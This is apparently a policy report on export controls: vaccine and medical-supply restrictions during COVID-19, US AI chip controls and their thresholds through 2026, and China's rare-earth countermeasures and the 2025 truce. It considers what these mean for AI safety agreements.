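Australia was not on the exempt list either. In early March, Italy refused to let AstraZeneca send 250,700 doses to Australia from a plant near Rome, and the Commission did not object. The Italian government argued that Australia was not a vulnerable country and that Europe was short of vaccine. By 24 March, the Commission had counted 380 approved exports, containing about 43 million doses, and this one refusal.

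However, the European Commission tightened the rules that day. Officials had to consider whether the destination country restricted its own exports of vaccines or their ingredients, and how many of its people it had already vaccinated. The Commission listed several extensions to the scheme, which lasted until the end of 2021.

### India's halt and the doses that never reached COVAX

Gavi, a vaccine partnership, set up COVAX with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the research funder CEPI so that countries could buy vaccines jointly, including those that could not afford to compete for them. COVAX depended heavily on one supplier, India's Serum Institute. An IMF discussion paper, quoted by the Indian news site The Wire, put the institute's share of the doses for COVAX's poorer members at about 85 per cent. India's halt on exports therefore affected those countries.

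1. On 24 February 2021 Ghana became the first country outside India to receive vaccine from COVAX, as Gavi (2021) announced. The 600,000 doses came from Serum. Gavi then published a plan to supply 142 participants with AstraZeneca's vaccine by the end of May.
2. Infections rose sharply in India in March, and the government stopped letting most vaccine out. It published no ban, and its foreign ministry denied on 2 April that there was one. But UNICEF, which handled deliveries, told Reuters of a "setback in securing export licenses" for Serum's vaccine (ABS-CBN News carried the report).
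3. On 25 March Gavi (2021) warned of delays. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum. It had expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April.
4. By 8 April COVAX had delivered just over 38 million doses, according to the WHO (2021), from all its manufacturers together.
5. In mid-May UNICEF's director, Henrietta Fore, said that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose and should have been at its 170 millionth. UNICEF attributed a shortfall of 140 million doses by the end of May to demand in India.
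6. The halt was still in force in September. Serum resumed deliveries to COVAX in late November.

Most of the people who went without vaccines were in Africa and the poorer parts of Asia. Health workers and older people who had received a first dose could not get a second on time. In late May the WHO's Africa office said the continent needed at least 20 million more AstraZeneca doses within six weeks just for second injections. A month later eight African countries had used up all the vaccine COVAX had sent them.

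*Halting India's Vaccine Exports* (Evenett and Linley, 2021) used a forecasting model to estimate how much longer each country would take to vaccinate 4 per cent of its population, India's own rate at the time, if India shipped no more doses. The average delay was about three months in the Asian countries that depended on India and more than two months in Africa. In the model, vaccination stopped completely in 18 Asian countries. These estimates assume a permanent halt with no replacement doses, so they overstate what happened. In July the United States ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX, though Bown notes that the order joined the existing queue and was not conditional on Pfizer expanding its capacity.

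The doses that stayed in India were needed there, because the country was suffering one of the worst waves of the pandemic. The 90 million doses that COVAX expected in March and April came to about six for every 100 Indians, and some may have been meant for India anyway, since it was one of the 64 economies that Serum was supplying through COVAX. Fortune (2021) reported that only 12.9 per cent of Indians were fully vaccinated in mid-September. Taylor, in *Will India's export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries?*, argues that the halt should have surprised nobody, and that India had led the way on donations while wealthier countries held back.

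COVAX had a contract with Serum and had helped pay for the company's extra capacity, but the vaccine still could not leave India without the government's permission. An AI agreement that promised countries chips or computing power in return for accepting limits would have the same weakness if most of the supply came from one country.

### Did the restrictions work?

Economists expect an export ban by a large producer to lower prices at home and raise them elsewhere. The WTO's 2020 paper explains that the benefit at home may not last, because lower prices discourage local production and encourage smuggling, and other governments may restrict the inputs that local factories need.

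The evidence on domestic supply is mixed. By the end of February 2021, American plants had supplied more than 100 million doses, making the United States the first country outside China to reach that total. Bown partly credits the priority contracts, but the government had also paid companies to build production lines before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. Those payments did not require export restrictions. The EU overtook the United States in total output in May, and India did so in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants about 1 billion. The shipment that Italy blocked contained one dose for every 1,800 people in the EU, so blocking it added almost nothing to Europe's supply, although the licensing rule may have discouraged other companies from applying to export.

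The effect on prices is harder to measure because demand for masks and vaccines soared everywhere at once, but there is better evidence from food. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to shield their own markets, including export restrictions and tariff cuts by importers, accounted for about 45 per cent of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008. Export restrictions can also outlast the emergency. The WTO paper cites a count of 251 restrictions on food exports between 2007 and 2012, of which 88 remained in place after the crisis.

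Restrictions spread from country to country. The EU's rule on protective equipment cited other countries' controls, and its March 2021 vaccine rule made reciprocity a formal test. Panjiva's *Serum Institute's export delay raises vaccine supply retaliation risk* warned that the Serum Institute could lose access to foreign ingredients because it had delayed its own exports. The United States instead sent supplies to the institute.

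Governments also had a political argument for restricting exports, which these findings do not address. Voters would not have accepted vaccines being flown abroad while their own relatives were dying, and a government that ignored them might have been forced into a complete ban. On this view, a licensing scheme with generous exemptions was what allowed exports to continue at all. Europe's record fits the argument well. Panjiva's *Serum Institute pleads for COVID-19 supplies as U.S. slashes API shipments* cites figures from April 2021 showing that the EU was exporting more doses than it delivered to its own members. The argument is weaker for India, which kept its halt in place for months after the worst of the wave had passed.

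The formal rules also did not show which countries were exporting. The EU had a published licensing law and exported vaccines on a huge scale. India and the United States both denied having a ban, but India shipped very little after March, and the United States had sent almost no vaccine abroad by then. A treaty monitor who looked only at published laws would have wrongly concluded that the EU was restricting exports more than the other two.

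### The chip shortage and Washington's request for data

Chips ran short from late 2020. Carmakers had cancelled orders when sales collapsed that spring, and chipmakers gave the capacity to companies making laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait. Huawei had added to demand by stockpiling chips before the August 2020 rule cut off its supply. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

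On 24 February 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which gave departments 100 days to review the supply of chips, large batteries, critical minerals and medicines. The order did not restrict trade. The resulting report, published in June, found that the American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. It recommended at least $50 billion in public funding for the industry and closer work with allies, and supported using export controls to protect America's technological advantage. The administration was already treating the chip shortage and competition with China as parts of one problem.

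In September the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers around the world about their stocks, delivery times and largest buyers. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other ways to get the information if companies did not cooperate. South Korean officials worried that answering would expose trade secrets, and TSMC said it would not reveal confidential information about its customers. More than 150 companies and organisations replied. Their answers showed that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

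Through the request, the US government got a useful overall picture from companies in friendly countries in about two months. It did not get the names of individual customers, which governments would want most if they had to verify limits on AI computing power.

### China's control on recommendation algorithms

On 28 August 2020 China revised its catalogue of restricted technology exports for the first time since 2008. The new entries included technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. The catalogue did not mention TikTok, but a Chinese trade scholar, Cui Fan, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance might need a licence and should consider suspending the sale talks. ByteDance promised to comply with the new export rules.

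This control gave the Chinese government a veto over a sale that the American government had ordered. It had nothing to do with scarcity, since ByteDance could have given a buyer a copy of the algorithm and kept its own. No sale took place that year, partly because American courts blocked the ban that Trump had threatened. When the two governments announced a framework for a deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm. The episode supports the prediction that restrictions provoke counter-controls. It also shows that China was willing to control exports of AI software nearly six years before the United States restricted AI models.

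### A shared shortage and a rivalry

The medical restrictions are an imperfect guide to AI because the exporting governments did not want the importers to fail. An infected neighbour was a danger to everyone, as FEMA recognised when it exempted Canada and Mexico. More production could end the shortage, and once there was enough vaccine, governments had little reason to keep it at home. American controls on AI chips are meant to leave China with fewer chips. Making more chips does not remove that motive, and this emergency has no foreseeable end.

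Most of the countries that lost supplies were also friendly or neutral toward the countries that restricted exports. Australia and Ghana, for example, were not competing with Italy or India for power. Their experience shows how far governments will go in breaking commitments to partners when supplies are short, but it is little evidence of how a rival responds to deliberate pressure. It is therefore more relevant to cooperation among the United States and its allies than to an agreement between the United States and China.

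### What governments built afterwards

Many governments responded by trying to depend less on imports. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. Companies that took the money could not significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years, so a measure meant to remedy the shortage also restricted a rival. The African Union wants the continent to make 60 per cent of the vaccines it uses by 2040, and in 2024 Gavi set up a fund of up to $1.2 billion to help African manufacturers.

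International rules changed less. Bown and Thomas Bollyky had proposed a vaccine investment and trade agreement, under which countries would coordinate their subsidies for vaccines and ingredients. Bown later acknowledged that it never caught on, though Bown (2023) developed the case for it further.

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. The agreement provides for a global supply and logistics network to estimate needs, identify suppliers and help distribute medical goods. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Countries cannot sign until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and the agreement takes effect only after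 60 ratifications.

The agreement's provisions on export restrictions largely repeat the G20 trade ministers' March 2020 statement that emergency measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. They do not let the WHO overrule a government that keeps goods at home. Under such an agreement, COVAX would have had a stronger claim on Serum's production in March 2021, but India could probably still have withheld the export licences.

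## US controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022, the United States has tightened its controls on AI chips for China, loosened them and tightened them again. The controls are the best available test of whether slowing a rival improves AI safety, because they restrict the input Chinese developers most often say they lack.

### October 2022: two thresholds and a way under them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sending China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. It would presume denial for most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mainly military reasons. According to BIS, China was using such chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions, and was using AI to monitor its citizens.

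The rule applied to factories abroad through new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had reworked for Huawei two years earlier. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. But BIS did not apply the new chip requirement to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in an American laboratory needed no extra licence under it to see the related technology. This exemption left some joint research unaffected.

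A chip needed a licence only if it crossed two thresholds. One was for speed, in a measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation*

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. The threshold was a score of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

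The other threshold was for connection speed, and the rule covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave the chips waiting for data.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16). Its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 scores about 15,800 and has faster connections. Exporting either chip to China required a licence.

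Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe them as basically the same chips with slower connections. The H800 is also slower at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, but this matters little for AI. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which has the full TPP of an H100, for about seven months in 2023, until the next rule stopped its sale.

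### The Netherlands and Japan join

The United States needed allies for its controls on chipmaking equipment. American companies make many of the machines in a chip plant, but ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could have taken over some of their Chinese sales. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Neither rule named China. The Netherlands already kept ASML's next generation of machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, from China.

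The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up, and they could still buy older models. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024.

Dutch and Japanese support for the US controls came sooner than most of Europe's action against Huawei, partly because only a few companies had to change what they sold. Washington also had leverage, because many of the chipmaking machines contain American parts and it could have extended its own rules to them. But the three governments were cooperating to restrict China, and their arrangement included no joint work on AI safety.

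### October 2023 and December 2024: closing the gaps

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency simplified the chip thresholds. It dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added a measure of how much processing power a chip packs into its area:

*Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

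Without the limit on performance density, a company could have avoided the speed limit of 4,800 by linking several smaller chips. Half an A100 would score only 2,496 for speed, but its area would also halve, so its density would still be about 6.0.

The revised control has two tiers. The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips that fall short of those limits but have one of the following:

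- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

| Nvidia chip | Calculation | TPP | Density | Connections, GB per second | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Crosses both | Upper tier |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Crosses speed only | Upper tier |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Crosses both | Upper tier |
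| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Crosses speed only | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Crosses connections only | Below both tiers |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density is just under 3.2.

BIS also widened the list of destinations and applied the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance that May that the controls cover these companies. Some companies had told BIS that the 2022 rule was so complex that smaller firms would block lawful sales to be safe, much as scientific societies had over-complied with the Huawei listing. BIS disputed that only a few specialists could understand the rule, but said it had tried to simplify it.

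In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its export controls to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. The new rules covered more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. The memory limit did not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, so H20 chips sold to China could still include them.

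### The H20: stopped, restarted and unwanted

TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so the H20 was good for running models despite being weak for training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, during trade talks with China, the administration said it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

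By then the Chinese government had turned against the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 and found that Beijing did not much want the chip, which counts against the idea that the US can trade chips for concessions. However, the H20 was old and deliberately weakened, so China might still accept a better chip.

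### The H200 and its conditions

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An applicant has to show, among other things, that:

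- American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to American customers
- the buyer will screen remote users to keep out prohibited organisations
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested samples from each shipment

The applicant must also list remote users from China and seven other countries. The last two requirements resemble what inspectors would need for an agreement on AI computing power, but only the US government receives the information.

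None of the conditions concerns AI safety. BIS could have required buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents, but did not. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so to qualify they must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export under each set of rules. When the export limit was the H20, the best US chip had 23.6 times its total processing performance (TPP). Allowing exports of the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. The ratio was the same under the 2022 rule, when the limit was the H800, because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP. These ratios compare single chips, but a country's total computing power also depends on how many chips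 it can buy.

Chatham House called the changes erratic and said they made planning difficult for allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Similar doubts could affect an AI agreement, since Chinese officials would have to judge how long an American promise on chips would last.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent H100 chips that they were not able to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule leaves much of that position in place, but a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies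 headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China.

"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one, so a supplier cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

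Press reports and law firms described parts of the rule differently:

- **Which data centres it covers.** Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes limits on data centres in embargoed countries. Both law firms describe a wider rule, which covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries.
- **Who must identify customers.** Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, mentions only overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule's text, as Johnson quotes it, also requires foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them.
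- **When it takes effect.** Tang reported that it applied immediately on 16 November. It took effect on publication, on 19 November. Data centres that already served the affected customers have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

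Online shops and social media companies are still allowed to rent chips for their recommendation systems. The same chips can train other models, so a data centre that relies on this exemption needs to know what its customer is running. Anyone verifying an agreement on AI training would face the same problem.

### A resignation and three bills

The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting against the company too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

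If Trump was right, good relations had delayed a control, and the scandal removed the reason for waiting. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because Congress had been working on the rental loophole since at least 2024. On the day BIS announced the rule, Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi. Three days earlier, in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), Mark MacCarthy expected tighter controls but did not expect them to stop the safety talks planned around that meeting.

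The scandal also helped three bills in Congress:

| Bill | What it would do | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips | In the Senate's version of the annual defence act |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | In the Senate's version of the annual defence act |
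| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department more authority over rented computing power | Passed by the House, waiting in the Senate |

The Senate's defence bill also included the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. According to MacCarthy, the Democratic leader in the House supported the export measures, and the Republican Speaker apparently did too. None of the three bills in the table was law by then. Congress usually finishes the defence act in December, which gave the first two bills their best chance of passing before the end of the year.

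The AI Overwatch Act would matter most for an agreement with China. If Congress could block licences, a president could no longer promise chips alone, without its consent. That would weaken chips as a bargaining tool, although a promise that Congress had accepted might be more credible. The MATCH Act would put an American threat behind an arrangement that the Dutch and Japanese governments joined by negotiation.

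### From weapons to a lead, and then to revenue

In 2022 and 2023 BIS justified the chip controls by their effect on China's armed forces, but the Biden administration also wanted a general technological lead from the start. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

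Under Trump, officials talked more openly about leadership and sales. Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to make its developers dependent on American technology, but not the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the H200 rule on "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and the need to stop China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's. The government's 15 per cent share of H20 revenue and 25 per cent tariff on H200s also gave it a financial interest in sales it had previously called a security risk.

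The remote-access rule has the most direct aim. BIS wrote that the rule would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. This wording covers commercial chatbots as well as weapons systems.

The controls' broad aim is defensible because the same model can write advertisements and plan a cyberattack. BIS also argued in 2022 that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which chips will serve which purpose. Still, broadening the aim makes it harder to persuade Chinese officials that the controls are a narrow security measure. None of the official reasons for the controls was to give developers more time for safety work.

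### How much the controls have slowed China

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The available estimates measure different parts of the effect, and each has a weakness.

**Computing power.** A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, an American research organisation, used public information on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines. The analysis also counts computers by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

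**Domestic chips.** Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Both figures imply fast growth from a low base, but Bloomberg's is a plan, and Huawei was still using chips made by TSMC. McGuire's estimate of 2 per cent of American output in 2026 also accounts for chip quality.

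**Diversion.** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Megaspeed alone did $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, according to Johnson, though most or all of the chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, where renting them to Chinese customers was legal. The Singapore and Malaysian governments are investigating.

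Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores on a scale that combines results from many tests. As of January 2026, the delay since 2023 had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. McGuire's figure of eight months in May 2026 is close to that average. On these estimates, after three and a half years of controls, Chinese models are still matching American scores, but months later.

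The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. This is partly because Chinese developers can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, or train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Companies also use a large share of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so a country with far less of it can still train a few very good models.

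Statements by Chinese developers give more direct evidence that a lack of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less, citing a shortage of computing power. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weaker results, but these two had little to gain from telling investors and customers that they would stay behind.

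### Slower progress and faster substitution

Brundage and Werner accept that the controls slowed China, but add that the controls also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the chips they had. For example, DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose connections to other chips were slow as a direct result of the 2022 rule, so its engineers wrote special software to move data between chips while the chips were calculating. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s. However, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

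Beijing has also pushed buyers towards Chinese hardware. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was at an early stage. MacCarthy argues that Chinese leaders accept weaker chips for a time because they consider permanent dependence on the United States worse, and that the controls' only effect is to help China become self-sufficient.

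That last claim leaves out the years in between. The controls can slow a country at first and help it later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without controls China would import 50 units of computing power a year and initially make 5, with domestic output growing by 40 per cent a year. With controls it would import 10, but domestic output would grow by 80 per cent a year.

| Year | New computing power without controls | New computing power with controls |
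|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 26 |
| 4 | 69 | 62 |
| 5 | 77 | 104 |

Both findings hold here. The controls reduce China's supply for more than four years, then leave it with a larger supply than it would have had without them. If domestic growth with controls were 50 per cent a year, supply would still be lower in year five, at 48 units. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly Chinese factories can expand without the best foreign machines, which depends as much on Dutch and Japanese controls as on American ones.

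So far the evidence fits the early years of the example. American firms still produce far more AI computing power than Chinese firms, and Chinese companies smuggle and rent Nvidia chips, which suggests that they do not yet consider Huawei's good enough. The Chinese government, which would have to make the concessions in a deal, is less interested in American chips than Chinese companies are.

### Whether anyone used the lead for safety

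In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if export controls gave democracies a clear lead in AI, they might be able to "spend" part of it on learning how their models work before building much more powerful ones.

The record since 2022 gives little support to that hope. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, and spent six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. The newspaper linked the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. All three are American, so restricting chips for China did not relieve that pressure.

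Developers have delayed some releases. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, and published it that August. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. This is the best example of a developer using its lead for safety, because the head start helped only while rivals lacked a comparable model. But Anthropic restricted access to a finished model and kept working on stronger ones.

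No leading American developer appears to have slowed the development of its models and cited the lead over China as what allowed it to do so. Supporters of controls can answer that the lead is meant to be used at a more dangerous stage of AI, and that companies would have tested even less if Chinese rivals had been closer behind, though both claims are hard to check.

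## China's rare-earth controls and the 2025 trade truce

While the United States was restricting chip exports, China built up controls on the minerals that go into chips, motors and weapons. By the summer of 2025 those controls had stopped production at car factories on three continents. That autumn the two governments negotiated over their export controls in the same talks, and each suspended some of its newest rules.

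### A Chinese system on the American model

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Like the American system, it has a list of controlled goods, a licensing office (in the Ministry of Commerce) and a list of restricted foreign buyers. It also allows China to retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm it.

Most of the big mineral controls came within days of a foreign restriction:

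| Foreign measure | China's mineral control |
|---|---|
| Dutch rule on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 |
| US chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Licences for more kinds of graphite, 20 October 2023 |
| US rule on chipmaking equipment and memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
| US "Liberation Day" tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 |
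| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Rules reaching foreign-made goods, 9 October 2025 |

This is good evidence that restrictions provoke counter-controls, though China first required licences for antimony exports in August 2024 without such an obvious trigger.

Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and germanium into fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August 2023, the month the licence requirement began. Exports resumed as the ministry issued licences, but the December 2024 ban stopped sales to American buyers. The ban also forbade people in other countries to pass Chinese supplies on to the United States.

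Rare earths gave China more leverage because it had a near monopoly on refining them and, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, made 94 per cent of high-performance permanent magnets in 2024. The seven elements it put under export controls in April 2025 include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

The April rule required licences for exports to every destination, and the ministry was slow to grant them. China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, 74 per cent less than a year earlier. Exports to the United States fell by 93 per cent, to 46 tonnes. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

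Washington had meanwhile stopped sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts to China. In June the two sides agreed to lift their restrictions in exchange. *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a 'GREAT' Win* (Ticong, 2025) reported that China would resume rare-earth exports and the United States would end certain export curbs. According to *Trump confirms rare earth deal with China*, on the news site Mining.com, Trump described a different exchange, in which China would supply magnets and American universities would admit Chinese students again.

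### The US affiliates rule

On 19 September 2025 Trump and Xi agreed by phone to meet in South Korea at the end of October. Ten days later BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named.

The rule added up the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company held 30 per cent of a manufacturer and another held 20 per cent, the manufacturer came under the restrictions. An exporter that couldn't work out who owned its customer had to apply for a licence.

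The rule immediately covered companies outside China. Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing mismanagement. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China, and Honda had to stop production at a car plant in Mexico.

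### China's reply reaches foreign factories

On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, on equipment and technology for processing them, and on some battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad, in three ways that resemble American rules:

- **Content.** A foreign-made magnet would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. The American threshold for controlled content is usually 25 per cent.
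- **Technology.** Certain foreign goods would need a licence if a factory made them with Chinese methods for refining rare earths or making magnets, even with no Chinese minerals in them. This is the closest match to the US foreign direct product rule.
- **Ownership.** The ministry would refuse licences, in principle, for companies on its own restricted lists and for subsidiaries they owned by half or more. The affiliates rule had used the same share ten days earlier.

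A Japanese company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium would have needed permission from China's commerce ministry to sell them to a German carmaker. The ministry would have decided case by case on sales for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

China had less experience than the United States in enforcing such rules abroad, and its ability to do so was not tested, because the truce came before the rule on foreign-made magnets was due to start on 1 December. China's complaints about the affiliates rule suggest that it helped provoke the October package. But rules this detailed probably took longer to write than the ten days between the two, so the affiliates rule may explain the package's timing better than its content.

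### From a tariff threat to a truce

On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November and export controls on "critical software", and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. Four days later, both countries began charging each other's ships new port fees. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October and agreed on the outline of a deal. Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October.

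Under the truce's central exchange, China would pause its sweeping rare-earth controls and the United States would roll back its expansion of restrictions on Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the United States also dropped the planned 100 per cent tariff.

| Measure | Under the 2025 truce | After November 2026 |
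|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 9 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended until 10 November 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
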